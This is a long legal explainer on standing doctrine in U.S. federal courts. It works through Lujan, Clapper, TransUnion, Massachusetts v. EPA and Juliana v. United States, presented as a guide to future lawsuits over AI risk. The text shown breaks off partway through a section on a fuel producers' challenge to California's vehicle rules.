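# Climate standing cases as a guide to lawsuits over AI risk: Massachusetts v. EPA and Juliana v. United States

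## What a plaintiff must show to be heard in federal court

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim in court. A tenant who falls through a rotten staircase plainly has standing to sue the landlord, but a passer-by who merely disapproves of the staircase does not. It is less obvious who may sue to prevent a harm that threatens everyone. U.S. federal courts have faced this question in cases about wildlife, government surveillance and climate change. The two best-known climate cases are Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), which a state won, and Juliana v. United States (2020), which a group of young people lost.

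The climate cases are the obvious precedent for AI-risk suits, meaning lawsuits that seek to prevent or reduce future large-scale harm from AI rather than compensation for past harm. Climate change and the feared harms of AI would both affect nearly everybody, and many companies and governments contribute to each. Plaintiffs in both kinds of suit also tend to ask for remedies that look more like policy than like a judgment between two parties.

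### Article III and the three-part test

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies" but defines neither word. The Supreme Court has long read them to mean that a federal judge may answer a legal question only when someone with a personal stake in the answer brings it. All other questions belong to Congress and the President. The standard test for a sufficient stake comes from the Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which sets out three requirements.

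The plaintiff needs an *injury in fact*, a harm that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent. A concrete harm is real but need not be physical (damage to a reputation can count). A particularized harm affects the plaintiff personally and individually. *Traceability* means that the injury is fairly attributable to the defendant's conduct rather than to the independent choices of someone outside the case. *Redressability* means that the order sought is likely to remedy the injury and that the court has the power to give it. Juliana failed because the court found that it lacked that power.

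The plaintiff carries the burden on all three, and the burden grows as the case goes on. General allegations are enough at the start. To get past summary judgment, where a judge decides whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff needs sworn statements of specific facts, and at trial the plaintiff must prove those facts.

The facts of *Lujan* show how strict this can be. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior to ensure that projects they fund do not threaten a protected species with extinction. In 1986 the government issued a rule limiting that duty to projects in the United States or on the high seas. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued and relied on the travels of two members to show standing. Joyce Kelly had visited Egypt and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile, and Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka and hoped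 to return to see elephants and leopards. American agencies were involved in large water projects in both places. The Court accepted that wanting to watch a wild animal is an interest that can support standing, but neither woman had definite plans to return, and Skilbred could say only that she would not go the next year. Justice Scalia wrote that such "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent.

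Four justices would also have rejected the suit on redressability. The agencies that funded the projects were not defendants, so an order against the Secretary might not have bound them. The Agency for International Development also supplied less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, and there was no evidence that the project would stop, or do less damage, without that share. This part of the opinion did not have a majority, but climate cases often involve defendants who contribute only a fraction of the harm.

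Under *Lujan*, standing also depends partly on whether the plaintiff is the one being regulated. People rarely have trouble establishing standing to challenge a regulation that applies to them. Standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when a plaintiff complains that the government has failed to regulate someone else, as in a suit to make an agency restrain an industry, because the outcome depends on how the unregulated party would respond.

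### Harm that has not happened yet

The leading case on future injury is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers, media organizations and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that widened the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The plaintiffs regularly spoke with people they thought were likely targets. An appeals court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their conversations. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four and said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

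In Clapper v. Amnesty International, the majority found that the harm the plaintiffs feared depended on five steps. The government would have to target their foreign contacts, and it would have to use the challenged law rather than one of its other powers. A special surveillance court would have to approve, the interception would have to succeed, and the plaintiffs would have to be part of the intercepted conversations. Several of these steps depended on the decisions of independent officials or judges, which the Court was unwilling to guess at. The plaintiffs replied that they had already spent effort and money to keep their conversations private. The majority answered that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money on a hypothetical danger. It also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs should have standing because otherwise nobody could sue.

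A literal reading of "certainly impending" would bar almost every suit about a risk. But in a footnote to the same opinion, the Court acknowledged that it has not always required literal certainty and has sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm. It added that the surveillance plaintiffs would have failed that test too. A year later, in Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus, the Court presented the two phrases as alternatives. In *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, the law professors Bradley and Young (2024) take this as a sign that such formulas are of limited use.

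Standing also depends on what the plaintiff asks for, and a past risk that never led to harm is not enough for damages. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021, reproduced by FindLaw), a credit-reporting company had flagged customers as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. A class of 8,185 people sued for damages. The Court found that 1,853 of them had standing because the company had sent misleading reports about them to outside businesses. The other 6,332 lacked standing because the same false alert in their files had created only a risk of future harm. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, with no injury to be compensated for.

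The rule is different for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The *TransUnion* majority said that a person exposed to a future harm may seek an injunction to prevent it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". The class had asked only for money, so this remark did not decide the case, and it restates older cases. It is still the more useful part of the opinion for anyone trying to prevent harm. A plaintiff who wants both money and an injunction must show standing for each.

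Courts have not settled how large a risk must be to give a plaintiff standing, and the decisions that Bradley and Young collect are hard to arrange on a single scale. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard the Natural Resources Defense Council's challenge to a rule on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of nonfatal skin cancer. The Council had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to fall ill, and the court found standing. In 2008 another appeals court reasoned the same way about a Florida voter-registration law that allegedly rejected 2% of minority registrants. About 200 members of the plaintiff organization were likely to come under the law, so the chance that it would reject at least one of them was 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

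In 2009, the Supreme Court rejected this sort of statistical argument in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*. The Sierra Club and other groups were contesting a rule that exempted small timber sales from public comment. They had hundreds of thousands of members who used the national forests, and Justice Breyer argued in dissent that at least one was virtually certain to encounter an unlawful sale. The majority required a specific member with plans to visit a specific place. The near certainty that someone would be harmed was therefore not enough, although a lower court had earlier accepted a one-in-200,000 risk to each member. Because *Summers* is more recent and comes from a higher court, a plaintiff today would be unwise to rely on statistics alone.

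Scholars have proposed clearer tests for when a risk of harm is enough for standing. Jonathan Nash would multiply the probability of a harm by its size and allow standing whenever the product is above zero. Bradford Mank would require a lifetime risk of death or serious injury of at least one in a million. Bradley and Young doubt that anyone can pick a number without being arbitrary, since the words "case" and "controversy" do not specify one. The probability also depends on how the injury is described. After a data breach, identity theft may be unlikely, but exposure to the *risk* of identity theft is already certain. Bradley and Young would instead have judges ask whether Congress or the common law recognizes the injury, and leave doubts about timing to ripeness, the doctrine that lets a court decline a case brought too early.

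Courts have not adopted Nash's proposed reform. The choice between Nash's approach and *Clapper* matters most when the feared harm is improbable but enormous. Under Nash's approach, the size of the harm would count in the plaintiff's favour. Under *Clapper*, a judge asks how likely and how imminent the harm is, and its size does not make up for its being unlikely or distant.

### Harm that everyone shares

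People can sue over a harm that affects everybody, though these cases are commonly misread to say otherwise. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* itself, in a separate opinion that Justice Souter joined, that it "does not matter how many persons have been injured" so long as the plaintiff is concretely and personally one of them. If a chemical leak poisons a whole city, for example, every resident has a claim.

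Federal courts refuse to hear a *generalized grievance*, a complaint about government or society that the plaintiff shares with everyone and that does not affect the plaintiff personally. The U.S. Supreme Court lists several examples in *Lujan*, including a 1922 challenge to the way the states had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment and a taxpayer's 1974 attempt to make the government disclose the CIA's spending. In both cases, the plaintiff's only stake was an interest in seeing officials obey the law.

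In FEC v. Akins (1998), by contrast, the Court let a group of voters sue over an injury that millions of others shared. The voters wanted information that, on their reading of election law, a lobbying organization had to disclose, and going without it was a concrete loss to each of them. Justice Scalia dissented, but he too accepted that a widely shared injury can be particularized if each person suffers a separate harm.

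It is less clear which side a shared *risk* falls on. As an appeals court judge in 2007, Brett Kavanaugh wrote that increased risk is abstract, because everyone in the population gets "the same dose" and nobody is singled out. Bradley and Young reply that each person's risk of cancer is a risk that *that person* will get cancer. Their reply seems logically right, but Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court and wrote the majority opinion in *TransUnion*.

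Kavanaugh also wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the agency's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, a drug used in medication abortions. The justices unanimously threw out the suit and, as Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog, did not decide whether the agency had acted properly. The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor sold the drug. They had suffered no injury to body or property, and federal conscience laws already protected them from having to take part in abortions. Kavanaugh accepted that their objections were sincere, but the ABA Journal quotes him as writing that a "desire to make a drug less available for others" does not give anyone standing. The same reasoning could be a problem for many campaigners who want to make a technology such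 as AI less available.

Congress can help such plaintiffs only up to a point. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue over a violation, but the Court held in *Lujan* that a plaintiff must still show an injury. *TransUnion* applies the same rule to suits against private companies, so an unharmed resident of Hawaii cannot sue a factory for polluting land in Maine, even if a statute says she can. Kennedy took a broader view of Congress's power in his *Lujan* opinion, writing that it may define new injuries and "articulate chains of causation" that courts would not otherwise have recognized, provided it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. The majority needed his vote and Souter's on this point, and lawyers have relied on the passage ever since.

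### Procedural rights

A statute does lighten the burden when it gives the plaintiff a *procedural right*, which is a right to have an agency follow a procedure or to challenge the agency's decision. The plaintiff then faces a less strict test of imminence and redressability. The U.S. Supreme Court explains this in a footnote to *Lujan*, using the example of a dam.

If a federal agency is about to license a dam without preparing the environmental impact statement that the law requires, a woman who lives next to the site has standing to sue. She would probably fail the usual test on two points, because she cannot show that the study would change the agency's decision, and because the dam will take years to build, so the flooding is not imminent in the ordinary sense. She has standing anyway because Congress created the procedure to protect interests like hers, and it would protect nobody if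 each neighbour first had to prove how the study would come out.

But she does need the house near the dam. Someone who lives at the other end of the country has the same legal complaint about the missing study but no standing to sue, because the dam does not threaten anything of theirs. The footnote relaxes the requirements of timing and remedy but still requires a concrete interest. Massachusetts relied on this relaxation fifteen years later in its case against the Environmental Protection Agency.

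### State courts

Article III binds only the federal courts. Each state sets its own standing rules, and some are more generous. Bradley and Young note that a state court may well be able to hear a claim that a statute was violated, even if the violation did the plaintiff no further harm and the statute is a federal one. Because the standing rules depend on which court hears the case, Article III applies in full to state-law claims brought in federal court. In 2023 a federal appeals court found no standing for a claim under a South Carolina statute for that reason.

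## Massachusetts v. EPA and the advantage given to states

In October 1999, nineteen private organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new motor vehicles. The Clean Air Act tells the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its Administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. EPA refused in 2003. It said that the Act gave it no authority over greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise even if it had the authority. It considered the link between these gases and rising temperatures uncertain, and it argued that rules for American cars might weaken the President's position in negotiations with developing countries.

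Massachusetts, eleven other states and several local governments joined the organizations in court, while ten states sided with EPA. The challengers lost in the appeals court in 2005 but won five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2007). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA's policy reasons had nothing to do with the scientific judgment Congress had asked for. The Court sent the petition back and told the agency to give reasons that the statute allows, but did not order it to regulate.

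### How the majority found standing

Only one plaintiff needs standing, so Stevens concentrated on Massachusetts. He began with the Clean Air Act, which lets people challenge EPA's final decisions in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. He treated this as a procedural right, which eases the tests of imminence and redressability. Massachusetts therefore had to show only "some possibility" that a win would lead the agency to reconsider.

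Justice Stevens then considered the plaintiff's status as a state. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia had sued copper companies in Tennessee because their air pollution was destroying forests, orchards and crops in Georgia. The state owned very little of the damaged land, but Justice Holmes wrote that a state has an interest "in all the earth and air within its domain", independent of its citizens' property rights. A state's interest in the land, health and welfare within its borders, apart from its interests as an owner, is called a *quasi-sovereign interest*.

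Stevens added that a state gives up some of its power to protect itself when it joins the Union. Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to force it to cut emissions, and it cannot negotiate a climate treaty with China. The federal government holds those powers, and Congress had ordered EPA to protect the states' residents from dangerous air pollution. Given the procedural right and the quasi-sovereign interest, Stevens wrote, Massachusetts was entitled to "special solicitude" in the standing analysis. He did not say which requirement this favourable treatment relaxed or by how much.

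Stevens based the injury on the state's property. Massachusetts owns much of its coast, including about 53 parks, beaches, reservations and wildlife sanctuaries. According to sworn statements that EPA had not contested, global sea levels rose by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century and the sea had begun to take the state's land. One state official expected a significant fraction of the coastal property to flood permanently or during storms, and the state estimated that repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The state's loss still counted as its own injury even though other coastal landowners faced the same threat.

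On traceability, EPA accepted that human emissions cause warming but argued that its refusal to regulate cars contributed too little to matter. Stevens answered that American transportation emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. If the sector had been a country, it would have ranked third, behind the European Union and China. He called this a "meaningful contribution". He added that agencies usually tackle large problems in small steps, so a rule against suing over small steps would defeat most challenges to regulatory decisions.

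Stevens treated redressability similarly. He reasoned that new standards would not reverse global warming but could slow or reduce it. Emissions from China and India were likely to grow, but lower American emissions would still slow the worldwide increase. He wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real", and that the relief sought would reduce it "to some extent".

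In a footnote he also quoted an appeals court's view that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability a plaintiff has to show. This resembles Jonathan Nash's proposal to multiply an injury's probability by its size, and it would help a plaintiff who fears an unlikely catastrophe. But the quoted sentence comes from a lower court and appears in a footnote about delayed remedies, and *Clapper*, decided six years later, supports the opposite view.

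### The dissent

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito, dissented from both the special treatment of states and the result. He read *Tennessee Copper* as a case about remedies, in which Georgia could get an injunction where a private landowner would have had to accept money. Nobody had doubted that the landowners were injured. The Clean Air Act's review provision also treats states and private parties alike.

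Roberts argued that the need for a quasi-sovereign interest makes it harder for a state to establish standing. In a *parens patriae* suit, which a state brings on behalf of its residents, the state must show this interest in addition to showing that the residents themselves were injured. The Court had also held in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923) that a state cannot sue the federal government on its residents' behalf, because the federal government represents the same citizens. Stevens replied that *Mellon* bars a state from suing to protect its citizens from a federal law, while Massachusetts was asserting its own rights under one.

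Roberts then went through the three requirements, taking the loss of coastal land as the injury:

- **Injury.** He found only one bare assertion in 43 declarations that the rising sea had already taken land, and the same witness said that Boston was also sinking. Another witness predicted a rise of 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the model used to map the losses had an average error of about 30 centimetres. A forecast stretching over a century, he wrote, made the requirement of imminence "utterly toothless".
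- **Traceability.** American motor vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases when all such gases are counted, and the Act covered only new ones. Roberts thought it impossible to trace a particular stretch of lost beach to a fraction of 4%.
- **Redressability.** About 80% of emissions came from outside the United States, and growth there would probably swamp any reduction. The majority had shown that regulation would lower emissions, but not that it would be likely to save any land in Massachusetts.

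The last objection is hard to answer if redress means preventing the loss of identifiable land. The majority could answer it only by treating reducing the risk as a remedy in itself. Roberts is less convincing on injury, because EPA had not challenged the state's evidence. Massachusetts would have had a harder case against a defendant who disputed the science.

### Which advantage mattered?

Stevens mentioned the procedural right and the quasi-sovereign interest in the same sentence and did not say whether either would have been enough alone. This matters to private plaintiffs, who can have a procedural right but not a quasi-sovereign interest. Stevenson (2007), in *Special Solicitude for State Standing*, read the Court as relaxing the standing requirements further because the plaintiff was a state. *The Latest Chapter in State Lawsuits Versus the Federal Government* (2023), a post on the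 legal blog Dorf on Law, likewise infers that a state can sometimes sue the federal government where a private party could not.

The procedural right seems to have mattered more than Massachusetts's status as a state. Massachusetts proved an ordinary landowner's injury, so it needed little help with that requirement. Its case was weaker on imminence and redressability, the two requirements that a procedural right relaxes. A private owner of a threatened beach, with the same evidence and the same right of review, could have made nearly the same argument.

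The law professor Katherine Mims Crocker doubts that special solicitude has mattered much in any court case. In *Not-So-Special Solicitude*, Crocker (2024) reviewed every federal appeals court opinion that discussed the idea in relation to state standing between the 2007 ruling and June 2023. The standing of a state or tribe was at issue in 50 of them. In 21, the judge rejected standing, so solicitude cannot have changed the result. In nine more, the judge found standing and said solicitude was unnecessary, and in another 16 a separate rule led to the same result, often because a private co-plaintiff already had standing. That leaves four opinions (8%) in which solicitude could have made a difference, and Crocker thinks the states might well have succeeded in those without it.

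Crocker also argues that states had no great advantage before 2007. An organization can sue over its own finances, over damage to its activities, or on behalf of its members. These grounds roughly match a state's interests as an owner, lawmaker and representative of its residents.

Crocker's count is good evidence that special solicitude rarely decides cases as a formal rule. It is weaker evidence about informal influence because, as she acknowledges, she did not compare how often states and private plaintiffs succeed, and her method could miss a judge who is more receptive to a state. Special solicitude may also encourage states to sue. The law professors Samuel Bray and William Baude, whom she quotes, blame it for a "barrage" of state suits against political opponents.

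### When states sued the emitters

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts sued the operators of fossil-fuel power plants instead of the regulator. They claimed that the plants' emissions were a public nuisance under federal common law, meaning law made by judges, so they had no statutory right like the one in *Massachusetts*.

The appeals court found standing for all of them. As Crocker recounts, it accepted the states' quasi-sovereign interest in protecting their populations and every plaintiff's interest in its own land, and it said it did not need special solicitude. Justice Sotomayor, who had sat on the case in the lower court, took no part in the Supreme Court's decision. Of the remaining eight justices, four thought that at least some plaintiffs had standing under *Massachusetts*, and four either thought the precedent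 could be distinguished or agreed with Roberts's dissent.

A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place but sets no precedent, so it remained unsettled who had standing to sue private emitters. The plaintiffs still lost, because all eight justices held that the Clean Air Act had displaced their federal common-law claims by giving EPA the job of regulating these emissions. The 2007 victory had helped bring about this defeat by establishing that the Act covers greenhouse gases. The justices left any state-law claims to the lower courts.

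### United States v. Texas

The next major test of state standing concerned immigration. In September 2021, Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas issued a memorandum that prioritized arresting and removing certain groups, including suspected terrorists and dangerous criminals. Texas and Louisiana said that federal statutes required more arrests and that the policy cost them money. The trial court agreed that the policy cost the states money.

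The Supreme Court threw out the suit in 2023. *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules* (Howe on the Court, 2023) gives the vote as 8–1, though only five justices shared the main reasoning. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for them that monetary costs are an injury, but that the injury must also be of a kind that federal courts have traditionally redressed. He relied on a 1973 decision that a citizen has no standing to contest a choice not to prosecute someone else. He reasoned that the executive exercises no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property when it declines to make an arrest, and that it has to decide how to use limited resources.

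Kavanaugh dealt with *Massachusetts* in a footnote. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, he wrote that the earlier decision "does not control this case" because it concerned the denial of a petition for rulemaking that a statute authorized. In 2007, Stevens had also distinguished refusals to make rules from decisions not to enforce them, noting that the refusals are less common, usually rest on legal rather than factual reasons, and must be explained publicly. But as a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy objects, the distinction does not explain why Texas received no special solicitude.

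Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, agreed that the states lacked standing, but on the ground that their injuries were not redressable. Federal law bars the lower courts from ordering immigration officials to change how they enforce the relevant statutes. Cancelling the memorandum would not have helped either, since officers would still have been free to decide whom to arrest. Gorsuch also asked how *Massachusetts* could be right if coercive power matters so much, since EPA had coerced nobody by declining to regulate. He found it "hard not to wonder" why the majority had ignored special solicitude, and he advised lower courts to leave the idea "on the shelf".

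Justice Alito dissented alone. He argued that Texas had shown an ordinary injury and that, even if the Court gave states no special solicitude, it should not treat them with "special hostility". According to Law & Crime, he also complained that the majority had endorsed "sweeping Executive Power".

### What the ruling changed

The Court held only that a state generally cannot ask a federal court to make the executive arrest or prosecute more people, even if the state can prove that the lack of enforcement costs it money. According to Oyez, a Supreme Court archive, the majority left room for exceptions, including claims of discriminatory prosecution and injuries that Congress has expressly made grounds for suit. In another footnote, Kavanaugh warned that federal policies frequently affect state budgets indirectly, and that a state's claim to standing can become "more attenuated" when it relies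 on such effects alone.

The Court did not overrule *Massachusetts*. A state can still challenge an agency's refusal to make a rule if a statute gives it that right and the refusal threatens its own land or money. Special solicitude is less secure. The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* suggests that the case may mark its "eclipse, or even demise". In E&E News' *Supreme Court takes aim at Mass. v. EPA in immigration ruling*, the law professor Jonathan Adler said that lower courts should now hesitate to give states "a significant leg up".

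Neither *United States v. Texas* nor the *Mellon* rule applies when a state sues a company. *Texas* concerned the federal government's discretion over arrests and prosecutions, and the *Mellon* rule concerns suits against the federal government. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the Court allowed Puerto Rico, which it treated like a state, to sue Virginia apple growers for allegedly discriminating against Puerto Rican workers. A company can still contest injury, traceability and redressability.

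Two other decisions from June 2023 show which state injuries the Court accepts. In *Haaland v. Brackeen*, Texas challenged a federal law that gives Native American families preference in adopting or fostering Native American children. The Court let Texas argue that the law unconstitutionally forced state officials to carry out a federal programme. But it did not let the state bring an equal-protection claim on behalf of its residents, citing the rule against *parens patriae* suits that Roberts had invoked in 2007.

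In *Biden v. Nebraska*, six states challenged a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. Missouri had standing because the plan would have cost its student-loan authority $44 million a year in fees, and the majority counted the authority as part of the state. A private loan company losing the same fees could also have sued, so Missouri needed no special treatment as a state.

The Court also limited *Massachusetts* in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a challenge to alleged government pressure on social media companies. Justice Alito argued in dissent that, as in *Massachusetts*, an order need only reduce an individual plaintiff's risk of harm "to some extent". Justice Barrett replied for the majority that this looser standard came from the special solicitude owed to a state, so an individual could not use it. The majority in *United States v. Texas* had already distinguished *Massachusetts*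 because it involved a procedural right. The safest plaintiff to rely on *Massachusetts* is therefore a state with a statutory right to challenge the agency's decision.

### The challenge to the endangerment repeal

In 2009 EPA made the judgment it had avoided in 2003, finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The agency repealed it in February 2026. Massachusetts and many other states, along with cities and environmental groups, have asked the appeals court in Washington, D.C. to overturn the repeal. In June, Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups were also suing over the procedure EPA had followed.

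The case has moved slowly. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, dates the first challenge to February 18 and describes an April order that put preliminary motions ahead of briefs on the merits (*Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). On July 29, about 20 states and many of their allies asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo part of its analysis. In mid-August the motions were still undecided and the court had set no timetable for the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a site that also opposes the challengers.

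The reported disputes have been about timing and EPA's evidence rather than standing. The court must still confirm that at least one challenger has standing, even if EPA does not raise the issue. The states are in much the same position as in 2007, since they are contesting a final decision under the Clean Air Act and can again point to threatened land.

One of EPA's reasons for the repeal could nevertheless revive the old argument against standing. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the states' July motion, in which they say that EPA now considers it "futile" to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. EPA offers this as a policy justification, but if it were true, restoring the finding might not remedy the states' injuries. The majority rejected a similar argument in 2007, and Roberts accepted it in dissent. By 2023 all five members of that majority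 had left the Court, while Roberts, Thomas and Alito were still there.

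## Juliana and the limits of what a court can order

The plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* were not a state and claimed no procedural right under a statute, so they lacked both of the advantages that Massachusetts had. Twenty-one children and young adults sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015, along with an environmental organization and a "representative of future generations", for whom the climate scientist James Hansen acted as guardian. They accused the government of permitting, authorizing and subsidizing fossil fuels for decades after it learned of the danger.

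The plaintiffs' main claim relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. They argued that it protects a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They wanted a declaration that the government had violated this right, and an injunction ordering it to prepare a plan for gradually ending emissions from fossil fuels and removing the surplus carbon dioxide already in the air.

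The trial judge, Ann Aiken, let the main claims go forward. In 2018 the Supreme Court turned down the government's request to halt the proceedings, calling it premature, but described the breadth of the claims as "striking". The trial never took place because the government obtained an early appeal. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to order the case dismissed for lack of standing.

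### Injury and traceability

In a majority opinion joined by Judge Mary Murguia, Judge Andrew Hurwitz called the plaintiffs' evidence compelling. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had stayed between 180 and 280 parts per million for hundreds of thousands of years and had now passed 410, with half of the recent increase coming in the last forty years. Temperatures had risen by 0.9 degrees Celsius and might rise by more than 6 by the end of the century. The Johnson administration had warned of the risk as early as 1965, yet American fossil fuel emissions reached 5.4 billion metric tons in 2014.

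The government disputed little of this but argued that the injuries were not particularized because climate change affects everyone. Hurwitz disagreed, since some plaintiffs had already been injured personally. Jaime B. said that water scarcity had forced her from her home and separated her from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. Levi D. had evacuated his coastal home several times because of flooding.

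Traceability was harder, because the same court had ruled in *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013) that five oil refineries had too small an effect on the climate to support standing. Hurwitz answered that the *Juliana* plaintiffs were blaming fifty years of national policy. The United States had produced over 25% of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012 and still produced about 15%, well above the 6% that had been enough in *Massachusetts*. About a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters, where companies need the government's permission to operate. The plaintiffs had not yet proved traceability but had shown enough to take the question to trial.

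### Whether an order would help

Hurwitz divided redressability into two requirements. The order the plaintiffs seek must be substantially likely to reduce their injuries, and the court must have the power to issue it.

He rejected the declaration on the first part. He wrote that it might comfort the plaintiffs but was unlikely to remedy their injuries without a further order.

The plaintiffs' own experts made the injunction harder to justify. None of them said ending federal leases and subsidies would by itself prevent further harm, since many of the emissions happened decades ago or came from foreign and private sources. One expert called for "nearly complete decarbonization", and another said the effort had to extend from efficient lighting to hydrogen-powered aircraft. The plaintiffs replied that an order would still reduce their injuries somewhat, as in *Massachusetts*. Hurwitz answered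 that the Supreme Court had accepted such limited relief in that case because the plaintiff was a state with a procedural right. He was "skeptical" that the injunction would help enough, but he assumed it would and decided the case on whether the court had the power to order it.

Judge Josephine Staton, a trial judge sitting on the panel, dissented. She saw the floods and droughts that the plaintiffs had suffered as only the first signs of the real injury, which was passing the point at which catastrophic warming becomes irreversible. She argued that every reduction in emissions matters more as that point gets closer, so an order that merely postponed it would be meaningful redress. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approached.

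Staton also read *Massachusetts* differently. She argued that a procedural right eases the plaintiff's burden of showing that the agency will act after losing in court. It does not affect whether lower emissions would reduce the harm, and the Supreme Court had already said they would. Her reading of the 2007 opinion is careful, but the Court later moved closer to Hurwitz's view in *Murthy v. Missouri* by reserving the looser standard for states.

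Hurwitz objected that Staton offered no way to measure how much reduction would be enough. He also doubted that her version of the injury would support standing. Staton had read the Constitution to bar the government from willfully destroying the nation, and Hurwitz replied that all citizens would feel "the dissolution of the Republic" equally, so it would not be a particularized injury.

That reply makes it hard for plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe to choose which injury to sue over. A flooded house is a personal injury, but a court order may not prevent the next flood. They could sue over the catastrophe instead, which an order might help to delay, but a judge may call that a generalized grievance. Hurwitz's doubt is hard to reconcile with his own statement that the number of people injured does not matter. A disaster large enough to end the country would also kill particular people, each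 of whom would have a personal stake in preventing it.

### Whether a court could give it

The injunction failed on the second part of the test. Hurwitz wrote that any effective plan would require "a host of complex policy decisions", such as how much to spend on public transport and how fast to move to renewable energy. The plaintiffs said the government could make those choices itself and the court need only order it to produce a plan. Hurwitz answered that a judge would then have to decide whether the plan was good enough and supervise it for decades. Congress would probably have to act as well.

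Hurwitz relied on *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot decide whether a state has drawn its electoral districts too much in one party's favour. The Court said that the Constitution supplies no "limited and precise" standard for judging when partisan districting has gone too far, though it did not say that extreme cases are lawful. One proposed test would have compared a state's map mathematically with a neutral one. Hurwitz reasoned that if that comparison was too difficult for judges to manage, a national energy plan must be too. The plaintiffs' experts had named a safe level of carbon dioxide, 350 parts per million, but they had not explained how a court could achieve it without ordering such a plan.

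Staton thought *Rucho* had little to do with the case, because *Rucho* concerned the allocation of political power and rested partly on the Constitution's assignment of elections to state legislatures and Congress. *Rucho* also applied the *political question* doctrine, under which courts leave certain issues to the other branches. Hurwitz said he was not applying that doctrine, and Staton replied that his reasoning blurred the difference between it and standing. She considered the tipping point a matter of scientific fact that the plaintiffs should have the chance to prove at trial. She also thought a judge could grant part of what they had asked for.

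For precedents, Staton turned to school desegregation, which courts supervised for decades, and to *Brown v. Plata* (2011), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce crowding in California's prisons. These cases show that a court can sometimes order a long and intrusive remedy. But the prison order capped the population at 137.5% of the buildings' design capacity, which a judge can check by counting prisoners. The figure of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide applies to the whole atmosphere, which had already passed it, and the American government controls only some of the sources of emissions. Her examples would better support an order with a target that the defendant can meet alone.

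### The second dismissal

The plaintiffs asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A judge called for a vote on rehearing, but it failed, according to the order in the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2021). The plaintiffs then amended their complaint, dropping their request for a court-ordered plan and relying on a request for a declaratory judgment. They cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision holding that even a token payment can redress a past injury.

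Aiken allowed the amendment in 2023. In May 2024 another Ninth Circuit panel granted the government a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order to a lower court, directing her to dismiss the case. It held that the 2020 ruling did not permit an amended complaint, and that a decision about damages did not change the rule on declarations. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2025. A refusal sets no precedent, so the 2020 ruling binds federal trial courts in the western states and is only persuasive elsewhere. The environmental lawyer Seth Jaffe (2025) wrote that the second dismissal had made him more skeptical about climate suits by citizens.

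### The fuel producers' case

Three months later the Supreme Court took a more generous view of redressability in a suit by producers of gasoline and other liquid fuels. EPA had approved California rules requiring carmakers to limit the average emissions of their new vehicles and build a certain share of electric ones. The fuel producers said the rules were reducing their sales. California replied that cancelling the approval would not help, because demand for electric cars was now strong enough that carmakers would build them anyway.

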